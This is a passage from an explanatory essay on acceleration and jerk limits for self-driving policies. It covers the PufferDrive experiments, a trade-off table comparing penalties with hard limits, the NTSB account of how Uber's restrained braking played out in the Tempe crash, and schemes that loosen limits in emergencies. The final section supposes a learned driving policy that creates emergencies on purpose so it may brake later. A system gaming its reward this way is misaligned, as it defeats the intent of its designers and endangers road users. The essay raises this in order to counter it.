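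Enforcing the aggressive limits lowered the share of vehicles reaching their goal by 1.85 percentage points. Rothenhäusler and colleagues write that enforcement "costs little" because this drop is small. But increases in collisions and off-road driving make up 1.63 of those points, so nearly all of the additional failures were accidents. Collisions rose to 3.4 times their earlier rate, or about 117 more per 10,000 vehicles, and off-road driving rose to 2.8 times, or about 46 more.

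Under the normal limits, the collision rate was 4.7 times the rate without limits. In more than half of the additional failures, the vehicle neither crashed nor arrived, presumably because it ran out of time. Rothenhäusler and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say that comfort limits restrict a car's ability to react defensively.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider the unlimited policies an unfair standard, because these achieved their low collision rate with manoeuvres outside the range of human driving. The objection is partly valid, since a jerk of 46 times the limit may be more than a real car can produce. But they also point out that the aggressive limits are well within what a car can physically do. A real car could brake or swerve harder than those limits allow and avoid some of the additional collisions.

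Besides ruling out emergency manoeuvres, the limits may also add collisions by making the controls harder to learn. A policy that commanded jerk directly, with limits on acceleration but jerk commands that could exceed the aggressive limits, collided in 1.16 percent of cases. Rothenhäusler and colleagues explain that this kind of control is harder to learn because a single action hardly changes the car's path. Searching each scene that ended in a collision for a safe path within the limits would show how many collisions the limits made unavoidable.

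As a rough comparison, the human recordings from the Waymo data had a collision rate of 0.6 percent in V-Max, although V-Max counts scenes with one ego vehicle and PufferDrive counts every vehicle. If people rarely exceed the aggressive limits, a car should be able to drive within them and collide less often than the limited policies did, but it would have to slow down earlier and keep more distance. The trained policy instead spent about 74 percent of its steps between the normal and aggressive limits for longitudinal acceleration, so it could not brake much harder when something went wrong.

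The adaptive method itself made little difference. Under the aggressive limits, its collision rate differed from the rate with clipping by no more than the variation between training runs. Under the normal limits, clipping led to fewer collisions. Grid collapse is a real defect, and the adaptive policy handled a hand-built slalom well, but most of the scenes evidently did not require such fine steering.

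### A price or a limit

The argument for a hard limit is that a penalty discourages harsh driving but cannot rule it out. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give GIGAFLOW's penalty for harsh acceleration and jerk as an example. They argue that the best policy under such a reward still breaks the limits whenever an evasive manoeuvre gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

In an emergency, that is what most passengers would want. Suppose a reward gives 0.1 points per step for normal progress, subtracts 100 points for a collision, and subtracts c points for each step outside the comfort limits. An emergency stop that breaks the limits for one second, or ten steps, loses 10c points. The table shows when harsh driving increases the total reward, ignoring discounting.

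| Penalty per step, c | An emergency stop pays if it cuts the chance of a collision by more than | A one-step jolt pays if it saves more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 percentage point | 0.1 s |
| 1 | 10 percentage points | 1 s |
| 5 | 50 percentage points | 5 s |

A comfort penalty low enough to allow emergency braking also allows jolts that save a fraction of a second. Raising the penalty prevents those jolts, but the car then brakes hard only when the risk of a crash is considerable. A larger collision penalty would help, but it could make an untrained policy stall. A hard limit is equivalent to an infinite comfort penalty, so the car would not exceed it even to avoid a certain crash.

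During training, a hard limit removes the need for a comfort penalty in the reward, so it avoids the stalls that such a penalty can cause. Exploration noise also stays within the limits, because the policy can try only permitted commands.

However, a limit gives the policy no incentive to drive gently within it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues present the 74 percent figure as evidence that the limits did not make the policy overcautious, but it also means that passengers are outside the normal comfort range for most of the ride. They suggest loosening the limits for a car that needs more room to react, though their policy would probably use that room in everyday driving too.

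They therefore recommend combining the two approaches, with a limit on what the car can do and a reward that shapes how it drives within that limit. Their experiments did not test this combination, or a policy trained with a comfort penalty and no limit, so the results only compare imposing a limit with giving the policy no incentive for comfort. A well-chosen penalty might have removed most of the routine jolts while keeping more of the emergency manoeuvres.

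### Restrained braking in the Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how the system restrained its own braking. The crash shows what a limit on braking can do in an emergency, although it is not a case of a policy exploiting a learned reward, because engineers had written these restraints into the system.

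Uber's system defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. When it detected one, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over during that time. If the hazard remained and braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision, the system braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without using maximum braking to reduce the force of the impact.

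Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. It did not cite passenger comfort, but the delay had a similar effect to a comfort limit because it prevented abrupt braking whether or not there was danger.

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle. |
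| 5.2 to 1.5 s | 45 to 44 mph | The system repeatedly changed its classification and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The system recognised an emergency and suppressed braking. |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator took hold of the steering wheel. |

When the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds were left. The jerk limit alone made full braking impossible in that time, because at 5 m/s³ a car needs 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s².

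A rough calculation from the NTSB's timeline separates the effect of the delay from that of the jerk limit. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact but kept its jerk limit of 5 m/s³, it would have struck the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. This calculation ignores brake lag and assumes the pedestrian would still have been in the car's path.

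She might not have been hit, because even a small loss of speed gives a pedestrian more time to get clear. Volvo simulated how the car's factory-installed emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, would have responded. It tested 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

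The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system while she was distracted by her phone. It did not include the braking limits or the delay in that finding. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

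The Board found that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads. It accepted that a brief delay before braking may be reasonable in a system that still produces false alarms, but said that the delay, combined with not braking to lessen the impact of a crash, reduced safety. It did not separately find that the jerk limit had contributed to the crash.

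After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay, raised the jerk limit and allowed the system to brake hard even if it could only soften an impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

The limits would not have mattered if the car had recognised the pedestrian earlier. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software identified her from 88 metres away and predicted that she would cross. A car travelling at 45 mph can stop within that distance by braking steadily at about 2.3 m/s², well within nuPlan's comfort limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues' policies did not have to recognise pedestrians from sensor data, so their collision rates do not include the effects of late recognition, which made the limits matter in Tempe.

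### Limits that loosen when a collision threatens

A car can have strict limits in ordinary driving and looser ones in an emergency. A draft standard for automated lane keeping from the Automotive Research Association of India (ARAI) defines a collision risk as imminent if a braking demand below 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision, and provides for a separate emergency manoeuvre in that case. Uber's system used a similar test to identify emergencies but responded by holding back braking.

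The limits in the PufferDrive experiment come from *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar*, which, according to Rothenhäusler and colleagues, already treated them as soft constraints on the planned path. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) describes a controller that repeatedly plans a short stretch of driving under a list of constraints. The designer decides in advance which constraints the controller may relax in each situation. In one test, another vehicle cuts in so close that the car may not be able to brake in time, and the controller loosens the comfort limits on lateral acceleration and jerk so that the car can change lanes.

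The limits can also change gradually. In *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* (2019), the ordinary motion limits shift towards those of an emergency stop as the car gets closer to other road users. This avoids a sudden switch between gentle and harsh driving, but it also narrows the car's options, because the limits increasingly favour stopping over other ways of avoiding a collision.

Another approach is to plan a normal path and an emergency path together, so that an emergency plan is always ready. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), a survey of safety methods, describes such systems but notes that calculating an emergency manoeuvre at every step takes a lot of computing power and is often unnecessary.

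All of these methods depend on recognising an emergency correctly. A false alarm lets the car brake or swerve harshly for no reason, which was Uber's concern, and a missed emergency leaves the strict limits in place when the car needs to exceed them. In Tempe, the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, so looser limits would have helped only during that time.

Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because a policy could learn to create emergencies. Suppose a car with a normal braking limit of 2 m/s² approaches a stationary queue at 20 m/s. It has to start braking 100 metres away and takes 10 seconds to reach the queue. If the limit loosens once stopping requires 5 m/s², the car can hold its speed until it is 40 metres away, brake hard and arrive after 7 seconds. A discounted reward for progress would favour the late stop, although the car then waits longer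 in the queue.

A designer could discourage this by adding a penalty for every step on which the car uses the looser limits. The penalty would have to exceed the value of the three seconds saved but be much smaller than the penalty for a collision. The hard limit would then apply in ordinary driving, and harsh braking in an emergency would again be penalized.
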